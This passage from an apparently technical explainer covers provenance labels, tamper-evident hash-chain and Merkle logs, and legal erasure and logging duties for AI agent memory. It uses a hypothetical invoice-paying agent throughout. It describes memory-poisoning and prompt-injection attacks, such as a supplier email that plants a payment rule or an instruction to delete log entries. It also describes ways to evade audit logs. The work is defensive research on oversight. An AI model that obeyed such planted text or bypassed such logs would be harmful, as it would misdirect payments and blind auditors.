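Shah and Kathrotia list four ways round the problem:

- Summarize trusted and untrusted material separately. The owner's messages would go into one summary and emails into another. The agent then can't store a conclusion that needs both.
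- Record the sources of each claim in the summary and label the claims one by one.
- Replace old tool output with placeholders instead of summarizing it, so no mixed text arises.
- Keep untrusted output in a named variable. The model can write "pay the amount in invoice_812", and the harness fills in the figure without showing the model the document.

*AgentKernel* (2026) describes a procedure for labelling claims one by one. It splits a conversation into segments with known sources, extracts possible memories, and identifies the segments that support each one. It then looks for the least restrictive label that those segments justify. A remark by the owner would therefore keep her authority even if the agent had read a hundred emails in the same session. The labels cover secrecy as well as trust, and the procedure can return more than one if none is clearly the least restrictive.

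Even correct sources aren't enough if the label names only the speaker. A model could write "The owner lets me pay small invoices" and cite entries 46 and 52, her two approvals. Both came from her, so the line would get her full authority. The label has to state what each source permits. In the notation used earlier for authority collapse, where Π(ℓ) is the set of actions that a label ℓ permits, the harness can require that a memory m with n sources satisfy

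Π(m) ⊆ Π(ℓ₁) ∪ ... ∪ Π(ℓₙ)

so that the memory permits nothing that none of its sources permitted. Entries 41, 46 and 52 permit the agent to mention the supplier's remark and to make two particular payments. Friday's $4,800 payment isn't among these, so the harness can block it without asking a model which words came from where. This is only an upper limit, however. The owner may have approved a payment while the bank account number came from a forged email, so details such as account numbers need labels of their own.

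The labels must also stay with information as it passes through tools. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory that limits how far a low-trust source can change what the agent believes. The memory blocked a false claim that came directly from the web. But the attack succeeded every time when the same claim came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data and the memory gave the claim the tool's level of trust. Giving the claim the trust level of its original source stopped the attack completely. According to the paper, the defense requires tracking each claim's original source, which is hard to implement. An invoice agent would need this tracking if its accounting software imported notes from suppliers' invoices.

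This protection can also block true corrections, because some of them come from low-trust sources. In the same study, the memory that resisted false claims gave the wrong answer when a low-trust source was right, while a simple memory that accepted everything gave the right one. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains that no label can avoid this, because a label records the channel through which a memory arrived, not whether the memory is true. In the paper's system, a program can lower the trust level of what it writes but can never raise it above the program's own.

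If a supplier emails that it has changed banks, the agent should keep the message and leave the current account number unchanged. It can store the new number as a contested value and ask the owner about it. If she confirms the change, ideally after calling the supplier on a phone number she already had, the agent records her answer as a new entry that carries her authority and links to the supplier's email.

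## Protecting the record from alteration and deleting from it when required

A log's sources and authority labels are useful only if nobody can change them afterwards. If somebody changes the source of entry 41 from "supplier's email" to "owner", the $5,000 rule looks legitimate, and every check that relies on the entry gives the wrong answer.

### Who might alter the record

The agent is one risk to the record because it runs commands and edits files. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents log to a simple data file that malicious skills or tools can overwrite. An agent could also damage the file by accident, such as while clearing disk space.

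An outsider usually can't reach the log directly, but may be able to get the agent to alter it. For example, a supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice that tells the agent to delete Tuesday's entry. Shah and Kathrotia assume this kind of attacker, who controls what the agent reads but can't change the harness.

The third possibility is the operator, who runs the software and owns the disk. Suppose an outside firm hosts the invoice agent, and the company's owner sues the firm over the $4,800 payment. The firm's log is the main evidence, and the firm could edit it before handing it over. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares such a log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

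The builder can deal with the first two risks by keeping the log in a store that only the harness can write to, so the agent can request new entries but can't change old ones. Linux can mark a file as append-only, but an administrator can remove the mark, so the agent must not have administrator rights. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping active approvals in the same protected store, because a rollback can remove those approvals from the session's history.

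None of this stops the operator, who controls the harness, from altering the record. The owner needs a tamper-evident log, and someone other than the operator has to hold part of the evidence.

### Chaining entries with hashes

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose somebody changes "Supplier" to "Owner" in the second of three entries. (The hashes are invented and shortened.)

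| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner: ask me before paying any invoice | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | Supplier: small invoices usually need no approval | 7c09 | 15dd |
| 3 | Owner: approved a payment of $1,200 | e2b6 | 90ae |

An auditor who recomputes the hashes finds that the second one doesn't match. The forger could replace 7c09 with 15dd, but then the third hash, e2b6, wouldn't match, because the harness computed it from 7c09. If the forger also recomputes every later hash, which takes a computer almost no time, the log is consistent again. Only someone with a copy of e2b6 can then tell that the last hash has changed.

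The harness could therefore email the latest hash, which is 32 bytes long with SHA-256, to the owner's accountant every night. An auditor can later recompute the chain up to any night and compare the result with that night's email. This reveals any change made after the email to entries that already existed when it was sent, but not changes to newer entries.

### Merkle trees

An auditor who wants to check only one entry in a hash chain needs all the entries after it to reach the last hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that a chain might need 800 MB to prove that a random event is in a log of 80 million events. Their design, based on a Merkle tree, needed about 3 KB.

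To build a Merkle tree, a program hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, the root. For four entries:

root = H( H(H(e₁), H(e₂)), H(H(e₃), H(e₄)) )

To prove that e₃ is in the log, the operator gives the auditor e₃ and two hashes, H(e₄) and H(H(e₁), H(e₂)). The auditor combines them and compares the result with a root he already holds. He never sees the other three entries, which helps if they concern other customers.

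Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A log of a million entries needs a proof of about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes.

Tamper-evident logs based on hash chains already existed in 2009, when Crosby and Wallach defined tamper evidence by what an auditor can demand and added a short proof that today's log extends an earlier one. If the auditor holds Wednesday's root hash and receives Friday's, the operator must show that both logs contain the same entries up to Wednesday. An operator who has since rewritten the log from Tuesday onward can't do this.

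Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to check the roots. An operator who knows that nobody will check a certain root can change the entries it covers. Random checks catch repeated tampering but may miss a single case. If an auditor checks one root in ten, an operator who tampers once has a 90% chance of escaping, while one who tampers on 50 separate occasions has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰).

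### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain with Merkle trees to record what agents do. For each action, the program saves what the model proposed, which rules the harness checked, who approved it, what ran and what changed. It also saves the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task.

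The program chains these events and builds a Merkle tree from every 100 events. It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous result and posts the new hash on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. The events themselves stay with the operator.

The team tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions, in four ways. The table shows how many of the ten changes a verifier detected.

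| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Hashes also posted publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swap two events | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Write a different history from some point on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The chain missed changes to the last event because each event stores the hash of the one before it, and no later event had yet stored the last one's hash. In the last row, where the operator is dishonest, both histories are internally valid, and only the outside copy shows which came first. These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the code works.

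Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, while plain logging in the same test took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The protection and the extra fields therefore add about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, although Bindschaedler and colleagues present the full 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as the overhead. An event that completes a batch of 100 can take about 30 milliseconds, because the program also prepares the blockchain transaction.

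At the prices the team assumed, protecting 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Events can be altered without detection until the program posts their batch. At one event per second, a batch of 100 fills in under two minutes, but an invoice agent that changes its memory 20 times a day would take five days to fill one. For that agent, it would be better to post a hash every night, however many events there are, so that none is exposed for more than about a day.

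Most builders don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. If two sides have agreed in advance on an auditor, a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is useful when the two sides haven't agreed on anyone to trust. The team didn't test these alternatives against its own system.

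Agent Flight Recorder also focuses on tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia note that it doesn't record compaction or consolidation, so the builder of the invoice agent would have to add events for Thursday night's job. The log may also need to record changes that don't alter a memory's text. *MutMem* (2026), for example, signs changes to a memory's weight in retrieval.

### MemLineage and the limits of signatures

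*MemLineage* protects the memory entries themselves. The owner, the agent and the tools each have their own private key, and the system signs every entry with its author's key. It records the entries' identifiers and signatures in a Merkle log. It also records which retrieved memories were in the context when the agent wrote a new one, and how strongly each influenced it. If the justification for a sensitive action traces back to an outside source, the harness can refuse the action.

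The paper tested three scripted attacks:

| Attack | No defense | Signatures and Merkle log | Derivation links as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants an entry without a registered key | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| An outsider gets the agent to save a planted entry under the agent's own key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| The agent summarizes an outsider's text and saves the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

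Signatures don't help in the last two cases because the agent itself wrote the entries. The invoice agent's line about $5,000 belongs in the third row. A tamper-evident log would preserve that line and prove that the agent wrote it, but it wouldn't prove that the owner had agreed to it.

The scripts contained no language model, so the table shows only that the rules work as designed. In a live test, an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex summarized an outside document in one session and retrieved the summary in the next. The agent made the attacker's tool call in 5 of 20 runs without a defense and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

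The influence scores are a weak point. If no source scores above the threshold, MemLineage treats the new entry as trusted. When a second model does the scoring, an attacker who tricks it into giving low scores could pass off outside text as trusted. The builder can change the default so that the system distrusts entries with no source above the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Counting every retrieved memory as a full influence also avoids the problem, but it marks too many harmless entries as untrusted.

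### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers only the events that reached the log. An agent might act through a channel that the harness doesn't monitor. Shah and Kathrotia add that an attacker could steer the agent into such a channel or flood the harness with events, and they leave both problems unsolved. An operator can also drop an event before the software numbers it, which leaves no gap in the sequence.

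The auditor can look for missing events by comparing the log with records that the operator doesn't control. For example, every payment on the company's bank statement should have a matching log entry. To check for missing memory changes, the auditor can rebuild the memory from the log and compare it with the live memory, though this won't reveal a line that somebody added and removed before the comparison without logging either change.

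Some processors can sign a statement of which software they are running, so an outsider could check that the operator was using the published recorder and not a modified one. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this as future work and say that it would make bypassing the recorder harder, but not impossible.

An entry may also have been false from the start. An attacker who takes over the harness can log invented events with valid hashes. Agent Flight Recorder accepts a limit that Schneier and Kelsey described in 1999, that a log can protect only the entries written before the takeover. Even without an attacker, an approval field that contains only the owner's name is no more reliable than the software that filled it in. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver sign the specific action. If the owner's phone holds her signing key, the hosting firm can't forge her approval.

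If no outside copy of a hash exists, the operator can replace the whole log, and every check will succeed. He can also delay sending the hashes until he knows which version he prefers, so somebody has to notice when the nightly email doesn't arrive. A hash can't restore a record that the operator destroys. It shows that he once had the record, but the auditor can't read it unless somebody else has a full copy.

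### When somebody has to delete an entry

Sometimes the operator has a legal duty to remove part of the record. Suppose the supplier's bookkeeper mentions in an email that she is on sick leave, and the agent saves this in its memory. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right to have an organization erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as when the organization no longer needs it. The right doesn't extend to data that the organization must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The company may have to keep the invoice for its taxes, but that hardly justifies keeping a note about the bookkeeper's health.

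Agents also save secrets by mistake. If the invoice agent writes the company's banking password into a note, the owner should change it before deleting the note, because someone may already have copied the password.

Keeping a full history multiplies the copies of a note. If a system takes a snapshot every 100 writes and the note stays in memory from write 2,000 to write 10,000, about 80 snapshots contain it. It may also be in transcripts, saved prompts and backups. Ding and colleagues treat it as a basic requirement that a deletion extend to everything derived from the deleted item, and warn that a deleted record can survive in derived data.

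With derivation links, a program can find that data the same way it would trace a fraudulent email. In-place rewriting leaves fewer copies, but the operator can't tell which lines came from the email and may have to search for her name. That search would miss a line such as "the supplier's bookkeeper is often ill", which doesn't name her.

### Removing the text and keeping the chain

If the chain's hashes cover the full text of each entry, deleting one entry makes the chain impossible to verify from that point. The builder can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the log:

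hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ, H(cᵢ, rᵢ))

Here cᵢ is the text, mᵢ is metadata such as the time and author, and rᵢ is a random value stored with the text. To erase the entry, the operator deletes cᵢ and rᵢ. An auditor can still check the chain, because this requires only the inner hash. The auditor can see that somebody wrote an entry on Tuesday at 14:31, but not what it said.

The random value prevents someone from recovering a deleted entry by guessing. Without it, anyone who suspects that the entry was a four-digit PIN can hash all 10,000 possibilities in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The information in mᵢ remains after the deletion, so the builder should keep names and subject lines out of it.

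Deleting text from backups is harder, but encryption can help. The harness encrypts each text and keeps the key elsewhere, so destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. Agent Flight Recorder can also encrypt its events, but the way it derives keys makes it difficult to erase just one event. It derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. Anyone with the batch key can therefore still read an event after its key is deleted, because they can recompute that key.

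Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key. By their formula, anyone with the master secret can recompute that key, so the operator would have to destroy the master secret too. A builder who expects erasure requests should give each entry its own random key. For 10,000 entries, 32-byte keys take up 320 KB. The keys need backups, since losing one by accident makes its entry unreadable, but the operator must also be able to delete a key from every backup.

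Whichever method is used, the operator should leave a marker so that nobody mistakes the gap for tampering or a fault. MemLineage adds a signed "tombstone" that names the deleted entry and the reason, and it keeps the original hash in the log. The tombstone prevents a secret deletion, but the operator still has to remove the text from the memory store. The marker mustn't reveal what was deleted, as "removed note about bookkeeper's sick leave" would. Programs that rebuild the memory must be able to handle these markers, because they can no longer reproduce the old text exactly.

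Crosby and Wallach offer a method for deleting many entries under a fixed rule. Suppose the company keeps everything its owner wrote and deletes suppliers' emails after a year. The harness flags each of the owner's entries, and every branch of the Merkle tree that contains one gets a flag too. The operator can then replace an unflagged branch with its hash, and an auditor can check that no flagged branch is missing.

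In a test on four million events, this method removed 98% of the events and 95% of the tree. After the deletion, the operator can no longer produce some of the proofs for roots from the deleted period, so auditors have to check those roots beforehand. The method also depends on the flags being correct. If the harness wrongly left an instruction from the owner unflagged, the operator could delete it and still pass the check.

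### Erasing from git

If the banking password entered a git repository at commit 200 of 1,000, removing it from the history changes the identifiers of that commit and the 800 after it, since each identifier depends on the one before. Derivation links that cite the old identifiers stop working, and signatures on the old commits don't carry over to the new ones. The server must temporarily accept a forced push, which the builder may have blocked to protect the history. Other people's copies still contain the password until their owners delete those copies.

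An auditor who holds an old hash cannot tell the rewritten history from a forgery by the hash alone. Before destroying the old version, the operator should have an independent reviewer compare it with the new one and confirm that only the password is gone. A separate log can then record the old and new identifiers, the reason for the change and the reviewer's name. It is easier to keep personal details and secrets out of git from the start, by putting them in a store where the operator can delete them and keeping only a pointer in the memory file.

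### Whether a remaining hash is personal data

A hash of the bookkeeper's sick note can't be read, but it may still count as data about her. *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* addresses this problem for blockchains, where data is hard to remove. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published the final version in July 2026.

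The EDPB's draft guidelines on blockchain warned that hashed or encrypted data can still be personal data and therefore subject to the GDPR, according to 2B Advice's *Blockchain and GDPR* (2025). The draft advised organizations to keep the data itself off the chain as far as possible and store only hashes or similar references on it. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the final text changed very little and rejects the idea that technical difficulty excuses a breach of the GDPR.

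The hashes in an ordinary log raise the same question as those in a blockchain. The GDPR's general test is whether anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Under that test, a plain hash of a short, guessable note could still identify the person even after the operator deletes the note. A hash made with a random value is much safer once that value is deleted, but a time and a supplier's name stored next to it might still point to the bookkeeper. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys meets legal requirements, which they say depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining information and the retention policy.

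An operator who posts hashes publicly should post only the root hash of each batch. Nobody can link that hash to the bookkeeper without the entries and hashes beneath it, which the operator controls.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Some operators also have a legal duty to keep logs under the EU AI Act, which sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether a person should get credit. An agent that pays a company's own bills probably isn't high-risk, but it would be if the company also used it to rank job applicants.

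Three articles concern logs:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and allow people to monitor the system in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months.
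- Article 26 places the same minimum on the deployer, the organization that uses the system, for logs under its control.

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month period. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment moved the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

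None of the three articles mentions an agent's memory. Article 12 covers events relevant to its purposes, which leaves room for interpretation. If a hiring agent's memory changes from "ask a person before rejecting anyone" to "reject applicants without a degree", the change clearly creates a risk, and there is a strong argument that the system has to log it. A note that the user prefers short emails probably falls outside Article 12. Since software can't reliably tell these two kinds of change apart in advance, the builder of a high-risk agent should log every memory change.

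Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. An ordinary log file could meet the duty even if the operator can edit it.

If memory changes do count, Anthropic's 30-day history and Google's 48 hours for deleted memories may be too short, and the operator would have to export the versions and keep them for the full six months. The export is another copy that may be subject to erasure requests, so it should also store the text separately from its hash.
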